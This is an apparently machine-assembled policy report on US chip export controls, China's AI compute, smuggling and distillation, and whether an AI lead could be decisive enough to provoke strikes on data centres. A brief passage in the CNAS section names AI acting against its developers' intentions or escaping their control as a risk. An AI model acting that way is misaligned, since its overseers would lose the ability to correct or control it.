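# Denying China Frontier AI: Whether It Would Be Decisive, and Whether States Would Bomb Data Centres

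## Why bombing data centres enters the argument about AI and China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build the strongest of them, and the United States government tries to keep China from getting equally capable models, mainly by restricting exports of the specialised chips that such models depend on. Export controls are a mild form of AI denial, which means any attempt to keep a rival from having frontier AI, whether by withholding inputs, sabotage or force.

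Supporters of the controls usually reason that AI will matter a great deal to national power. If it matters enough, a government that expects to lose the race has a motive to do something more drastic than smuggle chips. Frontier AI depends on data centres, which are large buildings that missiles can reach, so an argument about trade policy also becomes one about whether states would bomb them.

### Chips, power and buildings

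Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, code and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The computing power used to train and then run a model is called compute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter an AI race, reports a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. It also says that the leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data.

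Compute on this scale needs data centres, which are buildings or campuses that house and power computers. A rack of conventional servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The chips also need cooling, and some larger sites use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. Vogt and Kollars describe data centres as large, fixed, expensive and unable to work without local power, water and data lines.

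The research organisation Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres, most of them in the United States. Their computers have a combined power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site doubles every ten months in power and every seven months in computing capacity. If the seven-month trend continues, today's largest site by computing capacity will have less than a third of the record capacity in a year.

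Buildings of this kind are hard to hide. Epoch AI derives its estimates from satellite images and public permits, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such images as an independent check on what companies and permits disclose. But in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its tracker of 86 sites covered only about 44% of the world's AI compute, and public data on China are relatively sparse.

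Replacing a large site would be expensive and take some time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts construction costs in the tens of billions of dollars, although the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. The chips may be harder to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. Ben Thompson's *TSMC Risk*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in January 2026, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. At that time, the big technology companies were already reporting more demand for AI computing than they could supply. A company that lost a data centre in such a market would need chips that its competitors were also waiting for.

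However, a fire or a missile would not destroy everything of value. Training produces a file of numbers called model weights, and the developer can keep copies of it and of the code elsewhere. The know-how is in the heads of the staff and, to a large extent, in published research. In discussing export controls, Hendrycks and colleagues write that a government can count and track chips because they are physical objects, but not algorithms and data.

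*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which models what such strikes would achieve, points out that they cannot undo past progress in algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the calculations, each surviving chip can do as much training as two did before, and they will still know the method after an attack. An attack does remove the capacity to train new models and to run existing ones in large numbers. A stolen or rescued copy of a model's weights is therefore of limited use to a state with few chips to run it on.

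### The terms of the debate

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the common definition of AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. A single system that could do nearly any desk job in a ministry as well as the official who holds it would qualify. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND also requires AGI to be capable of improving itself autonomously. The difference affects the argument because people expect a small lead to grow into a large one through self-improvement.

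Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might, for example, design new weapons, and the factories to make them, faster than all the world's defence laboratories combined.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could not stop the leader from achieving its aims. A state that could reliably disable all of its rival's nuclear missiles before launch would probably have one. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes this from an "overwhelming" advantage, which would also let the leader win with almost no losses. Delaney notes that the United States could be nearly certain of prevailing over China and still run some risk of losing cities. Hendrycks and colleagues call a lead that upends the nuclear balance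 a "strategic monopoly", and one that leaves nuclear deterrence intact "subnuclear dominance". A government facing only subnuclear dominance would have much to worry about, but its nuclear missiles would still protect its survival.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later. For example, a state might bomb a half-built data centre because of the models its rival could train there in three years. A pre-emptive attack answers a threat that the attacker thinks is imminent, as when a state bombs a data centre because it expects the AI there to direct an assault on it within days. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that a pre-emptive war may be lawful, but a merely preventive one usually is not. Mueller also uses "preventive attack" to include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. "Kinetic strike" covers only physical attacks with weapons such as missiles, bombs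 or drones.

There are two main kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, a company might spread its chips over many sites so that no single raid could stop its work. (This is different from AI denial, which means keeping the technology from a rival.) Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, as when a government announces that it will answer a missile strike on its data centres with missiles on the attacker's industry. Mueller points out that the defender bears most of the burden of denial in advance, through spending and lost efficiency. Punishment looks less burdensome, but it works only if the attacker believes the threat and expects the victim to find out who was responsible.

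### The argument in six steps

Different writers have supplied the parts of the argument that links export controls to bombing. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI will be decisive: a state with a large enough lead in it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The United States can deny frontier AI to China, and so secure such a lead.
3. A state that faces permanent inferiority has reason to use force while it still can.
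4. The data centres and chip factories behind frontier AI are open to attack, and attacks would set the rival back.
5. Neither the United States nor China has struck the other's AI facilities.
6. Therefore either the two governments do not think that AI will be decisive, or something else restrains them.

Thompson came close to the first three steps in February 2025, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He reasoned that China had so far held off from moving against Taiwan partly because its relative position improved every year it waited. If the United States built militarily important AI while China was cut off, he wrote, that calculation would reverse, and "the prudent course is to move sooner rather than later". In his second article, he argued that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to put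 TSMC out of action, which missiles could do without an invasion. He concluded that Washington should let Chinese companies buy advanced chips, so that Beijing would keep a stake in the factories. Beijing might find a strike on TSMC easier to contemplate than one on American soil, since it regards Taiwan as its own territory.

The case for racing to superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. Katzke (2025) argues that, on the same assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between great powers. Anyone who relies on these assumptions to support export controls must also apply them to how China might respond.

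### Technology, military effect and belief

A technical answer would not settle whether AI will be decisive or whether Washington can deny it to China, though both claims are mainly about technology. A state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a tolerable cost, and CNAS warns that this may sometimes be unworkable. The political scientist James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, doubts the strongest version of the claim that AI will be decisive. He thinks AGI is unlikely to give any government high confidence in a disarming first strike against a state with well-prepared nuclear forces, because the operation is too complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys and unpredictable movement. Whether denial works depends on how tightly the controls on chips hold and how far better algorithms can make up for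 missing chips.

The fourth step concerns military effect. It assumes that weapons can reach the facilities and that a feasible attack would do enough damage to matter. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026 confirm the first claim for exposed sites in small states, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND analyst disputes the second claim, objecting that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and the RAND analyst may both be right, since each building can be vulnerable even if there are too many to destroy without nuclear weapons.

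Whether a state facing inferiority would use force depends on its beliefs and motives. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the real state of the technology. A government could attack over a danger that does not exist, or fail to act on a real one because its advisers have not noticed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reads RAND's research on preventive attack in the same way. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that the race does make war more likely, "if people believe in powerful AI". Delaney therefore frames the first premise of the sabotage argument as a claim about what China will expect.

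A state may also have a reason to use force and still not use it. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans go first and then copy them, expecting to make better use of the results. In that case espionage would serve Beijing better than bombing, which would hinder that plan. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war and judges the probability low in absolute terms.

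The public record shows that neither power has struck the other's facilities, but it covers only kinetic strikes. Mueller thinks it is safe to assume that no state could bombard American AI facilities from the air anonymously. Sabotage by cyberattack or a well-placed insider might go undetected, or the victim might not disclose it. The absence of known sabotage is therefore much weaker evidence of restraint than the absence of missile strikes.

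The sixth step infers what governments believe from how they behave, which is always risky. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* favours the first of its two explanations, that both governments have mostly overlooked the prospect of military domination through superintelligence and are competing to bring AI into their economies. Delaney, by contrast, lists reasons why even a government convinced of the danger might hold back. It might fear retaliation and a wider war. It might see no clear moment at which a rival's gradual progress becomes intolerable, or regard a missile strike on a civilian AI project as too far outside accepted conduct. It might also be confident that it could follow closely enough to prevent a decisive gap.

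"Something else" is thus a very wide category. It includes a government that thinks AI is decisive but doubts that the export controls will work, one that expects bombing to achieve too little, and one that believes all of the first four steps but thinks it still has several years before it must act.

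## US controls on chips and models: how much frontier AI Washington can deny China

Since October 2022, the United States has been trying to deny China frontier AI without using force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, does most of this work. So far, China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but its best models are only months behind the American ones.

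### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the calculations, with memory that feeds it data. BIS controls exports of both, and of the machines that make them, so that China cannot buy the best chips or easily build its own.

For finished chips, BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the operations a chip can do per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Exporters need a licence to sell chips above certain thresholds to China. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory layers that sits beside the processor and exchanges data with it very quickly. A fast processor with too little HBM spends much of its time waiting for data.

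The controls on equipment work more slowly. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and China cannot buy them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines that have to print the finest layers in several passes, which lowers output and raises costs. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process for Nvidia's upcoming chips. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that chip controls limit what China can acquire today, while equipment controls limit what it can produce for years to come.

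Many of the key suppliers are foreign, so Washington needs its allies. It persuaded the Netherlands and Japan, which have the main equipment makers outside the United States, to adopt their own limits in 2023. It also claims jurisdiction over allied companies. Under "foreign direct product" rules, a seller may need an American licence for goods made abroad with American technology, and almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. A Korean memory maker or a Taiwanese chip factory that ignored the rules would put its own supplies at risk. BIS extended the rules in December 2024, when it added controls on HBM and more equipment.

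### Four years of tightening and reversal

The October 2022 controls covered all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and BIS widened them a year later. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then developed a weaker chip for China, the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

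The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips, and BIS also used it to add a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took another 18 months to rescind it formally. In the meantime, companies were unsure which older restrictions still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a gap that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. Trump officials disputed that the gap had existed.

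The largest reversal concerned the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell but much more powerful than the H20. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. BIS implemented this in January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, said in its announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

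Few H200s reached China at first, and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in July. By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which was approving H200 imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the American licences were understood to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

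Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company's interim chief executive as saying that it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as its predecessor, the H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile equals roughly two-thirds of the AI compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce in 2026.

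### The rules in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is one of two bureau documents that set the main terms for chips. Under it, officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as the H200 does. Stronger chips face a presumption of denial, meaning officials will normally refuse.

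The exporter of an H200 must also meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sale may not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips remotely.

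The easier treatment applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial.

The second document, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It covers ordinary AI chips, although it calls all AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to replace the older term. Anyone supplying such chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one site or across several that work as one. Fewer than 600 chips at the January rule's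 performance ceiling would reach it, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

The November rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Most American companies can still supply their own sites there. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. BIS also made it harder for foreign factories to show that an advanced chip is not an AI chip when its designer is from a restricted country. The change matters because TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in Huawei's best chip of 2025.

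BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. So the White House's security staff were closing one route to American chips while the bureau was still licensing another.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has supplied a large part of China's compute. *Diversion and resale* estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, meaning as much compute as 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all China's AI compute.

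Epoch AI reached the figure by estimating the same flow in two ways. The first method added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The largest case was an indictment of Supermicro employees over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by their likely volumes. The first gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. In the first method, Epoch AI assumed a detection rate of about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%.

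Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz interprets this gap as a likely sign of smuggled chips in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. More recently, the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about a tenth of the computer power capacity at all the sites in Epoch AI's tracker.

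### Rented compute

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese developer could rent the same ones in Malaysia and use them over the internet. This was generally legal until November 2026, with some restrictions on users and purposes. Neither the smuggling estimates nor the figures for compute located in China include this rented compute.

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. It thinks Chinese developers may now train models at home and use overseas sites mainly to run them. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants after the February 2027 deadline, and on whether data centre operators can identify their real customers. Because a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary, BIS requires operators to look for indirect ownership.

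### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The copy learns from finished solutions, so it can skip much of the trial and error that went into the original. In *Adversarial Distillation*, which CNAS summarises, Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum describe campaigns by Chinese developers to gain unauthorised access to American models for this purpose. They argue that distillation allows progress at a speed and scale that would otherwise be impossible. But a developer that depends on distillation has to wait for the stronger model to appear, and it still needs chips to train its copy and serve its users.

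American companies also limit access themselves. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms. These policies matter more now that BIS has removed its export classification for model weights along with the Diffusion Rule. They stop customers who respect the terms of service, but are less effective against a developer that opens accounts through third parties, since a question asked for distillation can look like any other. Anthropic wants the government to disrupt distillation and tighten the chip controls. It has a commercial interest in both because it competes with Chinese developers.

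An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Export controls cannot recall weights once a developer has published them, and even the Diffusion Rule covered only closed models. At present, open weights help China mostly through its own developers, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed while Chinese companies release increasingly capable open ones. A Chinese company short of chips can start from a domestic competitor's published model instead of doing the initial training itself. Chinese open models also spread abroad, where the chip controls do little to stop others from running them.

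### Chips made in China

Domestic production is the only one of these routes that could eventually make the controls irrelevant, but it is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's own total of 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

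Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI reached its estimate of 1.5 million chips by adding up how many each source of memory could support. Half use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. About 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025, another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Huawei will probably exhaust the stockpile this year. If it then has to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China's whole supply in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

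Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips into one high-speed group, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's advantage in calculations per dollar at about 3.4 times, far less than its advantage per chip. A government willing to pay for more chips, buildings and electricity could get a lot of computing power from weak hardware, if it had enough memory.

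### China's share of compute and the lag of its models

Estimates of China's share differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the broadest estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production. Separately, Epoch AI has used sales to estimate who owns the chips. *US vs China*, an unofficial dashboard, reproduces an older count of known computing clusters.

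| Measure | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute acquired since 2022 | October 2026 | Customs records and estimates of domestic production | China about 10%, United States 72% |
| Compute owned by Chinese companies | End of 2025 | Chip sales, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% of the world total |
| Known computing clusters | March 2025 | Dataset covering 10–20% of world cluster performance | 110,000 H100-equivalents in China, 850,000 in the United States |

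The first two results differ less than they appear to. Smuggled chips came to about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so including them raises the Chinese-owned share to 8% or 9%. The 2026 model of strikes on AI infrastructure puts China's share at about 14%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the cluster data cover only verified Chinese systems and give a lower bound on China's share.

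The American share is still growing, reaching 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's import data. The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18% by number, well above its share of compute, because so many of its chips are weak.

The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It compared when each country's models reached the same level on an index of many tests. *US vs China* cites another comparison, from Stanford University's AI Index, based on a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The gap between the top American and Chinese models on that site fell from at least 17.5 percentage points in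 early 2023 to 2.7 in March 2026. These votes are a poor guide to performance on the hardest tasks, since many users cannot tell a good answer from an excellent one. Neither comparison covers models that companies have not released.

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than the difference in compute would suggest. The November 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold lead in compute with a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a sevenfold lead should be worth about 10 to 20 months. Distillation, rented chips and published research could each partly explain why Chinese models are closer than this. Another possible reason is that American compute is split among several competing developers and much of it is spent on serving customers.

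### Holding China back or speeding it up

The case that the controls hold China back rests mostly on hardware. Chinese buyers have paid one and a half to two times the normal price for some smuggled chips, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic ones were as good. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. American controls on chipmaking equipment and memory also keep Huawei from expanding faster.

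Critics reply that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry and a protected market for it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the 2022 measures sweeping and unilateral, and traces them to fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". There is good evidence that the industry is growing. Huawei's production will nearly double in 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found Chinese chips already running popular models and beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

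It is harder to show that the controls caused this. Hugging Face notes that China was working on its own chips for years before the AI boom. Beijing also kept out H20s and H200s at times when Washington was willing to sell them, so it seems to want independence whether or not it can buy American chips. That weakens the critics' case, but it also weakens Kessler's, because China cannot become dependent on chips it refuses to import.

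Both readings may be right over different periods. The controls can steer Chinese customers towards Huawei while preventing Huawei from serving them well. Until about 2030 the constraint on Huawei looks like the stronger effect, because HBM is scarce and SMIC relies on older machines. After that, much depends on whether Huawei's plan to stack layers of circuits works and whether China can build its own advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects neither to help much this decade.

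### Delay, a smaller quantity or exclusion

Washington has not kept China out of near-frontier AI, and export controls seem unlikely to do so. At the end of 2025, smuggled chips alone gave China about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had. Many different owners held these chips, but a determined government could bring some of them together. China also has capable researchers and a large body of published methods.

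A delay is more realistic. By public measures, China has lagged by well under a year on average, and the controls account for only part of that because American companies had a head start. The lag could grow if the November rule cuts off rented compute and Huawei runs out of foreign memory. It could shrink if Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong or if distillation gets easier.

The effect on quantity is larger and better documented. Developers need chips to run their models as well as to train them, and distillation does little to reduce the number needed to run them. A Chinese company might match an American model seven months later and still have the chips to run only a fraction as many copies for answering customers, writing software or carrying out research. So far, the controls have given Washington a lead of a few months if an advantage comes from reaching a capability first, and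 a considerably larger lead if it comes from having far more AI at work.

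## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive, and what Claude Mythos showed in 2026

An American lead of a few months in models, with several times as much compute, could give the United States a useful advantage, a large one or a decisive one. A useful advantage would let it do something valuable before rivals can, such as finding a flaw in their software that they do not know about. A large advantage would let it win most economic contests and probably a conventional war, although rivals with nuclear weapons could still protect their survival. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that protection.

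A useful advantage may be reason enough for export controls, but the fear that might drive a government to bomb data centres is mostly fear of a decisive one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds the condition that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Even an enormous lead would therefore not be decisive if it did not last.

### How a small lead could grow

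Most arguments that a lead would be decisive start from AI's ability to speed up AI research. Improving a model takes a lot of coding, testing and interpreting of results, and AI can do more and more of this. A developer can use a good model to build a better one, which then does the work better still. People call the runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI coding agents arguably already show its early stages. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If progress were ten times faster, a developer seven months behind would lag by almost six years of progress at the old rate.

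Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when such a lead would last. A leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have, and each gap can widen the others. The model also allows the quality gap to feed on itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma sets the upper limit for this effect as follows:

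- AI software currently doubles what a given amount of compute can achieve about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale.
- Only the leader automates AI research, and its software progress becomes four times as fast. The extra progress is three times the original rate.
- Half of this progress improves the general quality of the leader's technology, and only a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by the follower.

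Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5 a year. At that rate, if nothing else affects the gap, it doubles on the logarithmic scale about every 17 months. Technology that was 20% better than the follower's would be 44% better after 17 months, and more than twice as good after 33.

Runaway leads can also arise in the model without an intelligence explosion. Wider use of AI can produce data and experience that improve it, which encourages still wider use. Income from AI can also pay for more chips, which allow more use and bring in more income. This second loop would favour the United States because it already has more compute.

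Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. With a three-month head start, the leader's income after 20 years was at least 100 times the follower's in 39% to 46% of runs, depending on how quickly investment adjusted. With a 24-month head start, the share was 58% to 62%. The conditions for the follower to catch up held in 20% to 24% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start therefore led to a bigger gap by year 20, but the strength of the feedback loops determined whether the gap grew or shrank.

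These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the values evenly from deliberately wide ranges and some of the feedback effects have no precedent to estimate them from. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that it stays under control. For a government that is behind, the most relevant result is that intervention achieves much more while the gap is small, and generally does little once an intelligence explosion is under way. A follower that waits for proof that the lead is decisive may therefore wait too long.

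### Turning better models into power

A 100-fold gap in income would be a large advantage, but it would not by itself disarm a nuclear state. The military part of the argument comes from writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Superintelligence would bring hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's forces, swarms of autonomous drones, and impenetrable missile defences. The essay also predicts that robots would take over physical labour, and considers growth of tens of percent a year plausible.

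*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects similar statements. In one, Aschenbrenner writes that the military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". In another, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is retaliation, since the Aztecs could not destroy Spanish cities after losing at home.

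CNAS is more cautious. Its August 2026 report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and proposes five mechanisms through which it could affect the balance of power between the United States and China:

1. faster economic growth and higher output
2. more control over the information that reaches people around the world
3. new kinds of military power
4. AI that acts against its developers' intentions on a large scale, or that they can no longer control
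5. downstream political effects

Growth, influence over information and new weapons would mostly strengthen whichever state got AGI first. Losing control of AGI could hurt that state badly, perhaps before any other. Political effects could also weaken it, for example if AGI put many of its citizens out of work. CNAS recommends programmes to protect social cohesion by cushioning AGI's effects.

CNAS finds that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". AGI would have to carry out specific valuable tasks more cheaply or better than the alternatives. For instance, an AGI that designs an excellent submarine adds little to a navy whose shipyards already have more orders than they can fill. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a state can come second and still recover.

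### Whether nuclear forces would survive

Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI could cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only if its owner could use it to destroy a rival's weapons before launch or to build a nearly perfect defence against them.

If a country had 600 warheads, an illustrative figure, and an AI-assisted first strike destroyed 95% of them, 30 would survive. If a missile defence then stopped nine out of ten of those, three would still arrive, and each could destroy much of a city. Even if the attacker had a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the rest, there would be a 45% chance that at least one survived. To reduce that to 1%, the attacker's chance of missing each warhead would have to be about one in 60,000.

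In practice, warheads do not survive independently of one another, because many share a launcher. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview with two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A strike that missed one submarine could leave far more than 30 warheads. Finding submarines is as much a physics problem as a data analysis problem, because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is noisy. Delaney also considers the use of tiny AI-guided drones to jam the launch mechanisms of missiles, and expects that this too could leave dozens of warheads usable.

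How much the surviving weapons matter is partly a political question. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics hold that a strike that leaves 10% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal is pointless, because the retaliation would still devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" school, whose view has long been US government policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. On that view, the ability to launch a 95% effective strike would be valuable even if Washington never used it, because it would make American threats more believable. This would be a large advantage and could frighten Beijing a good deal, but a president who used it would still be risking American cities.

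A state with nuclear weapons can also resist a far richer one. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which size and strength mattered most. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. North Korea resists coercion even though the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic resources, according to the 80,000 Hours summary. That is ten times the gap Sytsma uses to mark extreme dominance.

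The best reply to Fearon is that AI might progress much faster than a rival could adapt its nuclear forces. Those forces survive because states adapt them to new threats, which takes time. Winter-Levy mentions research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to quieten its submarines and change how it used them. For part of the Cold War, the US Navy could therefore track them better than most people realise, though never well enough for a disarming strike. A rival facing rapid progress in AI might be more vulnerable than the Soviet Union was. It might not even notice, because it would see new sensors spread across an ocean but not a better program for analysing data from existing ones.

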